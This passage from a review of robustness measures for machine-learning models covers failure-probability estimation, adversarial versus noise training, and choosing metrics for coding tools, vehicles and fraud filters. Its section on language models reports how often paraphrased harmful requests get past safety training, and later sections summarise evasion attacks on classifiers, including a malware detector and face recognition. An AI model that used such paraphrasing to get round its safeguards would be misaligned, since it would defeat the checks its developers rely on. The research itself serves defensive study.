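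To check a network, Mangal and colleagues place two copies of it side by side so that a pair of inputs becomes one input to the combined network. A program then calculates a set of regions that contains every violating pair, along with some harmless ones. Sampling within these regions estimates how likely a violation is. Mangal and colleagues describe this method but do not test it. It could be hard to apply to photographs, because the definition covers only pairs within a small pixel distance of each other, and two photographs drawn independently are almost never that close. A model that gives the same output for every input also meets the definition.

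#### Adversarial density

Baluta and colleagues measure adversarial density, the model's failure rate on inputs within a given distance of a seed input. Their program, PROVERO, checks whether this density is below a threshold by running the model, without needing to inspect its weights.

PROVERO saves time by first comparing widely separated values of the density, which a few samples can tell apart. It compares values closer to the threshold only if the result is unclear. Suppose the threshold is 10%, the accepted error is 0.1 percentage points, and the required confidence is 99%. Always estimating the density to this precision takes more than 55 million samples, while PROVERO needs 4,246 if the true density is 30%. On three large photograph classifiers, it used roughly 640,000 to 740,000 samples per picture.

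Baluta and colleagues also turn the density back into a distance, which they call adversarial hardness. It is the largest radius at which PROVERO accepts that the density is below 0.1%. With their settings, acceptance rules out a density above 0.2% with 99% confidence. They compared hardness with the distances that two attacks found on 25 pictures for each network. The average correlation was 0.858 for one attack and 0.844 for the other, although individual correlations ranged from 0.39 to 0.99.

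Fairly flat boundaries should produce a positive correlation. With Gaussian noise and exactly flat boundaries, the largest σ that keeps failures below 0.1% would be d/3.09, and the correlation would be 1. The experiment therefore supports using distance to predict which pictures a given network will handle well under random noise.

Baluta and colleagues also suggest using hardness to compare networks. The correlations are weaker evidence for this, because they were calculated separately for each network. For example, hardness might be 10 times the attack distance on every picture for one network and 40 times for another. Both correlations would then be 1, but the network with the larger attack distances could have the smaller hardness.

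#### Multilevel splitting

Random sampling requires many samples when failures are rare. Estimating a failure probability of 4 in 10 million to within about 10% takes around 250 million samples. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, reduce this number with multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones.

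The method needs a score for how close the model is to failing. For a classifier, Webb and colleagues take the highest score of any wrong label and subtract the score of the right one. The result is negative while the classifier is right and reaches zero at a failure. The tester also chooses a distribution of inputs, such as all pictures within ε of a seed input, with equal probability. The method then works as follows:

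1. Draw N inputs from the distribution and compute the score of each.
2. Set a level that only the top 10% of the scores reach.
3. Discard the other inputs, then copy the remaining ones at random until there are N again.
4. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes its score below the level. The steps must also preserve the chosen distribution of inputs above the level.
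5. Set a new level from the new scores and repeat. Once at least 10% of the inputs are failures, record their exact share and stop.

Multiplying the shares gives the failure probability. If six rounds each keep 10% of the inputs and 40% of the inputs in the seventh are failures, the estimate is 0.1⁶ × 0.4, or 4 in 10 million. With 10,000 inputs and 1,000 steps per copy, this takes about 60 million runs of the model. If failures were ten times rarer, splitting would need one more round, while ordinary sampling would need ten times as many samples.

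If the model never fails, the levels could rise forever without reaching zero. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the estimated probability of failure falls below a chosen minimum and record it as zero, so a result of zero doesn't prove that there are no failures.

They tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. A verifier showed that 172 of the 500 properties they checked had at least one violation and the other 328 had none. Multilevel splitting found violations of all 172 and reported zero for the rest. Ordinary sampling with 10 billion samples missed violations of the eight properties that were violated least often. A typical run took about 3 seconds with splitting and 3 minutes with ordinary sampling.

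The method also worked on larger networks. For a CIFAR-100 classifier with about 2 million parameters, splitting took 5 to 15 minutes and its estimates agreed with those from ordinary sampling, which took about an hour. This comparison is possible only where failures are common enough for ordinary sampling to find them, so estimates for the rarest failures have less support.

Webb and colleagues say that the distance to the nearest failure reveals little about how common failures are. But they accept that the nearest failure may matter more when there is an effective attacker. An attacker can aim for a failure region that sampling can miss because its probability is tiny.

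Their picture experiments use uniform random changes to the pixels. The resulting probability is how often the model fails under that noise, so it applies to a camera on the road only if the camera's pictures vary in the same way. The method would be the same for a realistic distribution of rain or camera angles, but the tester would have to find out how often each amount of rain or angle occurs.

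### Weighting local failures by use

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, combine failure rates around many inputs into one probability for the operational profile. They divide the space of possible inputs into small cells and estimate two numbers for each: the probability w that an input in use falls in the cell, and the probability p that the classifier gets an input from that cell wrong. The overall failure probability is

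w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₘpₘ.

Each cell's weight comes from the density of previously collected inputs, and its local failure rate comes from sampling inside the cell. The earlier calculation for wet and dry road signs has the same form, with two weather conditions in place of cells.

Zhao and colleagues compare the classifier's outputs with the correct label. They make the cells small enough that every input in a cell should have the same correct label, using the smallest distance between examples with different labels as a guide. If all the labelled examples in a cell have the same label, they use that label for the whole cell. If the labels differ, they assume that the classifier always fails there. If a cell contains no labelled examples, they sample inputs from it and take the classifier's most common output as correct.

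Their main example comes from a challenge set by Siemens Mobility, in which a classifier must label points on a square. The closest data points with different labels were 0.004013 apart, so they used cells with a side of 0.004, which gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells. They also made two artificial data sets of the same kind.

| Data set | Error rate on test examples | Average failure rate, all cells equal | Average weighted by use |
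|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse artificial data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense artificial data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

Weighting raised the Siemens result by about two thirds because the classifier mostly failed near the middle of the square, where inputs were also most common. Weighting made little difference on the sparse data, which were spread more evenly.

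The gap between the weighted averages and the test error rates is harder to accept. If the test examples come from the operational profile, their error rate is a direct estimate of the failure probability. On the sparse data, the model's estimate is nearly ten times lower. Zhao and colleagues attribute such gaps to the classifier's robustness within cells. Another likely cause is the rule for empty cells. If the classifier is wrong throughout an empty cell, the rule treats the classifier's own vote as the correct label and counts the cell as free of failures. This would also explain why the gap is smallest for the dense data, where fewer cells are empty. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is a strong assumption when a classifier performs very badly.

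The published confidence limits also need checking. For the Siemens example, the upper limit is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. The paper gives a variance of 0.000004, or a standard deviation of 0.002. With these values, the paper's formula gives an upper limit of about 0.88%. The published limit fits the formula only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation rather than the variance.

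#### Too many cells

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of input values. If a digit picture has 784 pixels, splitting each pixel's brightness into two ranges would give 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, or about 10²³⁶. No data set could show how often inputs fall in each cell.

Zhao and colleagues therefore train a network that compresses each picture into a few numbers, 8 for digits and 16 for CIFAR-10. They estimate the operational profile in this smaller space and test only the cells with the highest probability, using multilevel splitting on the pictures. They tested 170,000 cells for digits at 0.43 seconds each and 23,000 for CIFAR-10 at 6.74 seconds each, which would take about 20 and 43 hours if the cells ran one after another. To be cautious, a tester can assume the classifier always fails in the untested cells, but the estimate is then useful only if inputs very rarely fall in those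 cells.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, which extends this work, instead tests a random sample of regions and takes a weighted average of the results. This change has a large effect. The digit classifiers in the two papers had identical training and test error rates, but the estimated failure probability was 3.7% in the first paper and 0.047% in the second. For CIFAR-10, where the error rates were almost identical, the estimates were 23% and 32%. The papers also define the regions differently, so part of the gap may reflect a different amount of noise. Even so, an engineer who needs to show a failure probability below 1% would reach opposite conclusions about the digit classifier from the two estimates.

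The method is easier to apply when there are few inputs. The extended paper tests it on CORONET, an 11-input decision tool for cancer patients with Covid-19. The estimates agreed with those from ordinary sampling, and rare failures were easier to find when the changes to the inputs were very small.

#### Failure probability beside mean distance

The extended paper also reports failure probabilities alongside average distances for the same networks. It estimates the distances with DeepFool, including for adversarially trained networks.

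| Network | Estimated failure probability | Mean DeepFool distance |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary training | 0.047% | 0.198 |
| Digits, adversarial training | 0.018% | 0.514 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 31.5% | 0.032 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 9.7% | 0.337 |

For each kind of picture, the network with the larger mean distance also has the lower failure probability. For digits, the distance is 2.6 times as large and the failure probability is 2.7 times lower. For CIFAR-10, the distance is almost 11 times as large, but the failure probability is only 3.3 times lower.

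Across the table, mean distance alone doesn't determine failure probability. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network has a larger mean distance than the ordinary digit network, but its estimated failure probability is about 200 times as high. An engineer therefore can't set one minimum distance for all applications and expect a similar failure probability in each. The comparison doesn't rank the two networks, because the images and the sizes of the tested regions differ.

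The extended paper lists probabilities for single pictures as small as 1.93 × 10⁻²² and 1.92 × 10⁻²². Both are almost exactly e⁻⁵⁰, so they are probably the minimum at which the program stopped, not measured failure rates. Differences at this scale have no practical importance. A classifier that processes a billion pictures a day would take about 14 billion years to reach 5 × 10²¹ pictures, the number at which one such failure becomes likely.

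### Operational adversarial examples

An estimate of the operational profile can also help testers decide which failures to look for. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, define operational adversarial examples as failures that are relatively likely to occur in use. The definition excludes deliberate attacks, despite the name, because an attacker's behaviour is hard to describe with a probability distribution.

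The motivation comes from Adams's 1984 study of conventional software, which found that about a third of the bugs in some systems were so rare that each would take around 5,000 years of ordinary use to appear. Fixing such a bug hardly changes how often users meet a failure, so a team with limited time should first look for bugs that cause failures more often.

A failure can be realistic without being operational. A photograph of a Stop sign half covered in snow is realistic, but a delivery robot in Singapore will never take one. If the robot's classifier gets that photograph wrong, the error may determine the classifier's distance to failure without affecting its reliability.

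Zhao and colleagues propose a testing cycle with five steps:

1. Estimate the operational profile and build a data set that represents it.
2. Choose seed inputs that are common in use and likely to be near a failure.
3. Search around each seed input for failures that look natural, using the gradient to guide the search.
4. Retrain the model on the failures.
5. Estimate the failure probability again, and repeat the cycle from step 2 if it is still too high.

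Step 3 of the cycle is similar to the search for a distance to failure, except that the likelihood of a variant matters as well as its distance. Drawing test inputs strictly from the operational profile would give a fair estimate of the failure probability but find few failures. Following the gradient finds more failures, but their number does not show how often the model fails, so the cycle estimates the failure probability in a separate step. The proposal contains no experiments, so it is unknown whether the cycle improves reliability faster than ordinary testing.

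The same idea could improve the programming tests by Paul and colleagues, which treat every rewording in the scenario domain alike. A tester with a log of real requests could estimate how often programmers use each wording and ignore those below a minimum frequency when searching for the nearest failure. The tester would need to choose this minimum carefully, because many rare wordings can add up. For example, 1,000 rewordings that each account for 0.01% of requests together account for 10%, and a tester who ignores them all could miss a large share of the failures that programmers encounter.

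For these requests, the tester can also estimate the failure probability directly. Each request has only about 236 variants, so the tester can run them all instead of stopping at the first failure, then add up the frequencies of those that fail. With 900 requests, this takes about 212,000 runs per model and gives both the distance to failure and the failure probability for the tested wordings.

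## Whether resistance to attack brings resistance to ordinary variation

Adversarial training exposes a network to attacks while it learns. At each step, a program searches within a perturbation budget for the change to a training input that most increases the network's error, then adjusts the network to give the right answer on the changed input.

Developers use this method against attackers, but it would also be useful if it helped a model handle rain, blur or a reworded request. Some researchers test this by training a network against attacks and measuring how it copes with ordinary changes. Others score many networks on both kinds of robustness and look for a correlation, which can exist even if training for one kind doesn't improve the other. Neither result guarantees that an attack score predicts failures in use, because many real inputs are not altered versions of test pictures.

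### Better in noise, worse in fog

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) compared networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training, adversarial training, or training on images with added Gaussian noise. The table gives their accuracy on the corrupted images in Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark, averaged over five levels of severity.

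| Change to the pictures | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all kinds | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Shot noise (grain) | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |

Ford and colleagues expected adversarial training's gain under random noise, since moving a fairly flat decision boundary away from a picture also makes noise less likely to cause an error. But adversarial training seriously reduced accuracy in fog and low contrast. At the most severe contrast level, the ordinary network classified 85.7% of pictures correctly and the adversarially trained one 55.3%.

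In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues explain this pattern by spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness changes across a picture. Grain spoils fine detail because it differs from one pixel to the next (high frequency), while fog spoils broad patterns of light and dark because it changes large areas together (low frequency). Yin and colleagues argue that adversarial training and noise training both make a network rely less on fine detail and more on broad patterns, so it copes better with grain but worse with fog.

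To check this, they added noise of a fixed Euclidean length, confined to a band of frequencies. The ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the other two in the lowest band, but the other two did far better at high frequencies. Attacks on the adversarially trained network produced lower-frequency changes than attacks on the ordinary one.

However, frequency doesn't explain everything. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, its accuracy in the heaviest fog was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for ordinary training. In contrast, training with a varied mixture of picture changes called AutoAugment raised average accuracy on the corrupted pictures to 86%, compared with 77% for ordinary training and 81% for adversarial training. Accuracy on unaltered pictures also rose slightly.

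Whether adversarial training helps overall depends on how the results are averaged. In Yin and colleagues' tests, it raised average accuracy but worsened the benchmark's score from 100 to 108 (higher is worse). That score averages the ratios of the network's error rates to those of a baseline, here the ordinary network instead of AlexNet. Adversarial training cut errors under glass blur from 43% to 20%, a ratio of 0.46, and raised errors in fog from 10% to 27%, a ratio of 2.7. The gain of 23 points under glass blur outweighs the loss of 17 points in fog when accuracy is averaged, but the loss in fog outweighs the gain when the ratios are averaged.

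Even the file format of the test images can change the result. Ford and colleagues also trained an ImageNet classifier on noisy photographs. When they applied fog directly to the test photographs, noise training lowered average accuracy from 60% to 54%. On the benchmark's published files, which are compressed JPEGs, the networks trained with and without noise both averaged about 52%. Compression adds faint artefacts, and noise training probably helped the network handle them well enough to hide the harm in fog.

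Adversarial training does not always improve accuracy under noise either. On handwritten digits with Gaussian noise, an adversarially trained network was 78.2% accurate and an ordinary one 96.9%. Under pepper noise, which overwrites random pixels, the figures were 27.5% and 81.4%. Ford and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that the adversarially trained network had learned to apply a brightness threshold to each pixel. A threshold cancels small changes in brightness but does not protect against a pixel changing completely.

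### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Adversarially trained networks usually get fewer unaltered pictures right. In Yin and colleagues' tests, accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures was 96.3% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. A robustness score that leaves out this loss of accuracy can rank the wrong network higher.

In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared training methods using 229 networks and seven image datasets. They measured accuracy under attack and probabilistic robustness, the chance that a correct output stays correct under random noise. They found that adversarial training usually beats methods designed for random noise on both measures, and cautiously suggested that there may be little practical need for the specialised methods.

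Their noise score covers only the pictures that a network gets right without noise, whereas their attack score covers every picture. Zhang and colleagues argue that an output that stays wrong isn't meaningfully robust. That is a good reason to count pictures that the network initially gets wrong as failures, but leaving them out means that the comparison ignores the loss of accuracy.

Multiplying the noise score by ordinary accuracy accounts for any loss of ordinary accuracy. The product is the chance that a network classifies a picture correctly both before and after the noise is added. The table applies this calculation to four networks of the same design on CIFAR-10. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, and the noise shifts each one by a random amount up to the stated limit.

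| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Published noise score, limit 0.08 | Right before and after noise, limit 0.03 | Limit 0.08 | Limit 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 76.2% | 92.6% | 72.3% | 44.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.3% | 96.2% | 92.8% | 89.8% | 79.6% |
| Adversarial, standard | 83.8% | 97.9% | 83.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| Adversarial, most accurate variant | 87.6% | 97.9% | 87.2% | 85.7% | 82.9% |

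Both adversarially trained networks beat the noise-trained one on the published score. But over all pictures, the noise-trained network leads at limits of 0.03 and 0.08, and only the more accurate adversarial variant overtakes it at 0.12. These results cover a single design and data set, but they weaken the case for adversarial training where nobody is attacking.

Noise training cannot replace adversarial training where attacks are likely. Under the strongest attack, the standard adversarially trained network was 46.3% accurate, while the accuracy of a network trained on uniform noise fell to zero. But adversarial training is slower, taking 30 seconds for each pass through the training images, compared with 3 seconds for uniform noise.

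*PRBench* reports better results for adversarial training than Yin and colleagues do, and much of the difference comes from which image changes each tested. *PRBench* uses noise that varies independently from pixel to pixel, and Yin and colleagues also found gains for that kind of noise. *PRBench* does not test fog or low contrast, where Yin and colleagues found the losses. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered accuracy in heavy rain by about 4 points, which fits this explanation.

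Some training methods compromise by teaching a network to withstand most changes near an input instead of all of them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes this approach and reports that it eases the conflict between robustness and accuracy. *PRBench* includes a method of this type that concentrates on the random changes that cause the largest errors. Its ordinary accuracy was 89.9%, better than that of standard adversarial training, but training with plain Gaussian noise gave higher ordinary accuracy and higher noise scores at all three limits in the table.

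*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) still trains on attacked examples but gives less weight to the most harmful ones. It weights each example by e^(−c × loss), where the loss measures the network's error and c is a constant. With c = 1, two examples with losses of 1 and 3 get weights of 88% and 12%, while standard adversarial training would weight them equally. The paper reports consistent gains in probabilistic robustness.

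### Correlation between the scores

In the main CIFAR-10 comparison in *PRBench*, networks that resist attacks also score well in noise. This pattern comes mostly from a difference between two groups. The seven networks trained with attacks do well on both scores, and the others do badly under the strongest attack. Among the seven, networks that resist attacks better tend to score lower in noise. The network with the lowest accuracy under the strongest attack (44.0%) has the highest noise score at a limit of 0.08 (98.1%), and the rank correlation between the two scores is −0.68. The seven noise scores lie within 1.4 points of each other, so chance could explain this tendency, but attack scores would not help a developer choose among these networks for noisy conditions.

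A noise test can still help expose a defence that doesn't work. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that had only made failures harder for an attacker's search to find, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. However, a developer can't reject a defence on this evidence alone, because the digit network did resist small changes and still did worse in noise.

### New photographs and neighbouring video frames

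In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers on both unmodified and altered pictures. One test set, ImageNetV2, contains new photographs that some of the same researchers had gathered earlier to reproduce the original test set. For the 78 networks with standard training, accuracy on the original test set predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly.

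Taori and colleagues therefore measured what robustness training adds beyond this trend. Effective robustness is a network's accuracy on the new pictures minus the accuracy the trend predicts. Relative robustness is its accuracy on the new pictures minus the accuracy of the same network without robustness training.

Effective robustness and relative robustness can have opposite signs. Suppose the trend predicts 78% accuracy on new pictures for a network with 90% ordinary accuracy, and 65% for one with 80%. Adversarial training lowers a network's ordinary accuracy from 90% to 80%, and the network then gets 70% of the new pictures right. Its effective robustness is +5 points, because the trend predicts 65%. If the original network was on the trend, it got 78% right, so the relative robustness is −8 points and users would have been better off with the original.

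Among networks with robustness training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to artificial corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to attacks. Resistance to attack was therefore of almost no use in predicting how a network would handle new photographs, after accounting for ordinary accuracy. A few corruptions, such as blur and brightness changes, were better predictors than the average, but training on them did not produce substantial effective robustness.

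Adversarially trained networks showed more effective robustness on video than on new photographs. Taori and colleagues took a frame together with up to ten neighbours on either side, and scored each network on the frame it handled worst. This is close to the idea of operational distance, because a camera produced every variant and the worst one determines the score. The adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of videos and 4.9 on another, probably because neighbouring frames differ only slightly, as attacked pictures do, whereas new photographs show different objects and scenes.

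The lower starting accuracy still cancelled the benefit. For ResNet50, a common network design, relative robustness averaged −8.5 points on the first set of videos and −0.7 on the second. The ordinary networks lost more accuracy between a frame and its neighbours, but their starting accuracy was so much higher that they were still right more often on the worst frames.

Adversarial training did better on a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. One adversarially trained network with an added noise-removal component gained 22.7 points in effective robustness and 5.7 in relative robustness. Yin and colleagues' explanation could apply here, since a painting may preserve an object's broad shape better than its fine detail. Training on larger and more varied image collections was the only approach that helped on several kinds of natural change, but the gains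 were small. On ImageNetV2, the best network trained this way reduced the loss of accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

None of these test sets includes a system's failures in use, so they can't show how well either score predicts a failure probability. The networks also date from 2020 or earlier. But on the kind of new data closest to the original test set, plain accuracy predicted performance far better than resistance to attack did.

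### Rewording and attacks on language models

For language models, much ordinary variation consists of rewording. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B lost 6 to 10 percentage points of accuracy when multiple-choice science questions were reworded, though some rewordings turned a wrong answer into a right one. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) points out that researchers usually choose rewordings for similar meaning and variety, without looking for the patterns that cause failure. Such tests measure the average effect of rewording and may miss the nearest failure.

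Rewording also changes the results of safety tests. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compares harmful requests in 44 languages with paraphrases of the same requests. The table shows how often the requests succeeded.

| Model | Main wording | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 9.3% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.1% | 6.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Paraphrasing raised the success rate of harmful requests by fewer percentage points in the models that resisted more of them. But the relative increase was about a fifth for each of Olmo, Llama and GPT-OSS, so the more resistant models were not proportionally less sensitive to wording.

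*Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) measures how often models give way when a user challenges them, using three wordings for each case. Results on whether a model held its position agreed only moderately across wordings, although the broad ranking of models was stable. An attack score from a single wording may therefore be adequate for comparing models but unreliable for a particular case.

*Same Question, Different Words* (2025) presents the closest equivalent to adversarial training. Its method searches a model's internal numerical representation for changes that stand in for difficult rewordings, then trains the model on them. This improved performance across ordinary rewordings without reducing performance on commonsense reasoning. In the same experiments, the Euclidean distance between a reworded question and the original correlated with response quality, which gives some support to measuring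 rewordings by distance.

This is evidence that a worst-case search can improve ordinary robustness when the search imitates the changes that users make. It doesn't show that training a model to refuse harmful requests would make its answers to harmless questions more consistent. To find out, researchers would need to give the same models reworded versions of both harmful and harmless requests before and after the safety training.

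## Which measure suits which decision

To choose a measure, a decision-maker needs to know where the changed inputs will come from and how serious a failure will be. Both differ widely between buying a programming tool, approving part of a vehicle, running a fraud filter and releasing a model to the public.

### Choosing between two coding assistants

Suppose a company is choosing between two coding assistants. The inputs vary because its programmers word similar requests differently, and none of them wants a wrong program. Most failures take a few minutes to fix by rewording the request or repairing the program, but a faulty program that nobody notices can do far more harm.

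The company mainly needs to know each assistant's failure probability, which is how often it gets a request wrong. Mean distance to failure is a useful second measure because it indicates how carefully programmers have to word their requests. In the tests by Paul and colleagues, the nearest failing variant typically had two or three words replaced, each with roughly its second or third closest word in GloVe. They conclude that a change of this size will, on average, make a model write an incorrect program. That overstates the result, because the search finds the nearest failure, and other variants with three replaced words may pass.

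Counting replaced words doesn't show which assistant is better either, because the ranking depends on the search order. When Paul and colleagues searched in order of RoBERTa similarity, the first failing variant had 2.7 replaced words on average for Gemini Pro and 2.0 for Codex. When they searched in order of distance between points, the averages were 2.5 and 2.7. All four of their models are now old, so a buyer has to repeat the test. It should preferably use the company's own kind of work, because the models in the published tests were less robust on multi-threading, regular expressions and data structures than on arrays and strings.

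For each variant, Paul and colleagues needed about 18 seconds to query the model, 320 seconds to generate test data and 16 seconds to run the programs. Finding the first failure took about 15 queries per request for Gemini Pro, so testing 900 requests would occupy one computer for about 56 days. Running all the variants to get a failure probability as well would take about 2.4 years. The company could spread the work over many computers. It could also test just one wording of each request, drawn at random in proportion to how often programmers use it, which would take less than four days and estimate a failure rate of 10% to within about 2 percentage points.

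Neither measure covers how a generated program handles unexpected data. *A Preliminary Study on the Robustness of Code Generation* (2025) uses "robustness" in this other sense and looks for faults such as a missing check for empty values. An assistant that writes the same fragile program for every wording of a request would have a large distance to failure, so the company has to test the programs on invalid inputs too.

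### Accepting a vision component for a vehicle

A vehicle's camera encounters rain, low sun, dirt and worn signs even when no one intends harm, and people can be injured if it misses a sign. The engineer who accepts or rejects the component needs to know how often it will fail in use and what failure rate is acceptable.

Safety engineers derive the tolerable failure rate from the whole system. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* gives the example of a camera system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. Losing the warning is a minor hazard because pilots also look out for the signs. The limit is therefore one loss in 1,000 flight hours. Engineers then divide this allowance among the components using a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure. Missed signs are allowed in 4 of every 10,000 flights.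 The paper assumes two signs per flight, so the detector's target is at most 2 misses per 10,000 signs.

The detector gets 12 images of each sign, and the system confirms the sign if enough of them, say six, contain a detection. If misses in different images were independent, the detector could miss the sign in 12% of images and still meet the target. But fog affects all 12 images alike. If the detector misses a sign either in every image or in none, it can miss only 0.02% of images and still meet the target. The engineer therefore can't derive the failure rate from accuracy on single images without knowing how often bad conditions last for the whole sequence.

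Distance to failure can help an engineer calculate how likely a sign detector is to fail in fog. If the detector fails at every fog density above the one where it first fails, the engineer can measure the density at which it first misses each sign and combine these measurements with weather records of how often fog is at least that thick. The distances also help the engineer decide when the vehicle should slow down or stop. A low percentile suits this decision better than the mean, because the detector may already be missing many signs at the mean distance.

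The engineer also needs evidence from driving. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of collecting it. Mile-based testing lets situations arise at their natural rate, which gives a direct estimate of the failure rate but may take millions or billions of miles. Scenario-based testing concentrates on difficult situations, usually in simulation. Manufacturers favour it because it is cheaper and safer, but a long list of passed scenarios doesn't show how likely a crash still is. To estimate that, testers have to weight each scenario by how often it occurs and check that simulated failure rates match real ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither method is always better.

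If a component has no failures in n independent trials, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure probability is below about 3/n. To show with that confidence that the component meets the target of 2 in 10,000, the tester therefore needs about 15,000 independent sign encounters without a miss. A software update can make these results outdated.

Somebody could also attack the vehicle, for example with stickers like those Eykholt and colleagues put on a Stop sign. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that this attacker is unrealistic. A person who wants cars to miss a Stop sign can knock it over or cover it with a bag, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Wind also blows signs over, some junctions lack a sign they should have, and people wear shirts with road signs printed on them.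 Designers have to keep the vehicle safe in all these cases, so they can't rely on the classifier alone.

Gilmer and colleagues accept that a subtle attack may go unnoticed for longer than a bag over a sign. This is a reason to test a few attacks that somebody could carry out on a street, but a weak reason to reject a component for low robust accuracy under invisible pixel changes, particularly if the more robust alternative misses ordinary signs more often.

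### Defending a fraud or malware filter

Fraudsters and malware authors earn money when a filter fails, so they choose inputs that make it fail. A filter can err by letting an attack through or by blocking an honest customer or a harmless program.

Mean distance to failure is a poor measure for choosing a filter that attackers will try to evade. The tester starts from typical inputs and looks for the smallest change that causes a failure, but an attacker can start from whichever input is easiest to disguise and change it as much as necessary. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a malware author can rewrite any part of a program as long as it still does its damage. The useful measure is the share of attacks the filter stops when attackers can make any change that preserves their purpose. This is a form of robust accuracy with a limit on the attacker's time or money instead of on distance.

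A filter that resists small changes may do badly on this measure. Gilmer and colleagues tested a handwritten-digit classifier that nobody had broken with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. When they altered only the background, leaving the digit easy to read, its accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing lines across the picture at random angles caused an error after a median of six attempts.

An attacker may be able to cause an error without altering any inputs, by submitting ordinary ones until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Adversarial training can make it easier by raising the error rate on ordinary inputs. In Yin and colleagues' work, the ordinarily trained network had an error rate of 3.7% and the adversarially trained one 12.7%, so an attacker needs an average of 27 independent attempts against the first and 8 against the second.

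#### When a robust model is worth its cost

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies should manage attacks by other means. They compare the expected cost of errors with a normal model and with a robust one. Let A be the normal model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that the robust model gives up. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack fools the normal model, and that the robust model handles attacks as well as it handles ordinary inputs. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when

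z = A × p.

With a normal accuracy of 95% and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust model is worthwhile only if its accuracy is above 94.05%. This threshold doesn't account for the extra computation needed to train it, which can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much.

However, a successful fraud may cost far more than an ordinary error, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge. If it costs r times as much, their assumptions give a break-even loss of z = rpA / (1 − p + rp). The table shows this loss for a normal model with 95% accuracy.

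| Share of inputs that are attacks | Attack costs the same as an ordinary error | 10 times as much | 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01 points | 0.09 points | 0.9 points |
| 1% | 0.95 points | 8.7 points | 48 points |

The calculation probably overstates the benefit of robust models, because they usually do worse under attack than on ordinary inputs. The standard adversarially trained network in Zhang and colleagues' tests, for example, was only 46.3% accurate under the strongest attack. If a robust filter stops a share s of attacks, the break-even loss is rps / (1 − p). With s = 46.3%, p = 1% and r = 10, the break-even loss is 4.7 points instead of 8.7. A company therefore needs a realistic estimate of s, as well as ordinary accuracy, before it can decide.

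Raff and colleagues also describe ways to reduce p without changing the model. A company can require registration or a credit card, add handwritten rules, and retrain often enough that an attack soon stops working. By carefully rechecking a random sample of decisions, it can put an upper limit on the share of attacks. Secrecy also helps. In tests they cite, attackers with imperfect knowledge of a model succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with full knowledge.

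Raff and colleagues give the example of a Chinese government tax system that used face recognition to approve invoices. Criminals animated stolen photographs to pass the check and obtained $77 million. The researchers suggest that registering people in person and giving each a cryptographic key would have protected the system better than a more robust face recogniser.

Raff and colleagues reach a different conclusion about Cylance's commercial malware detector, which anyone could buy and study. Researchers extracted its list of trusted programs and found that malware passed as harmless once they inserted pieces of text from that list. Raff and colleagues say that robust machine learning was one of the few workable remedies. They also recommend giving robustness priority in banks, governments and companies that supply models to others, so their exceptions include a bank's fraud filter.

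#### Attackers who adapt

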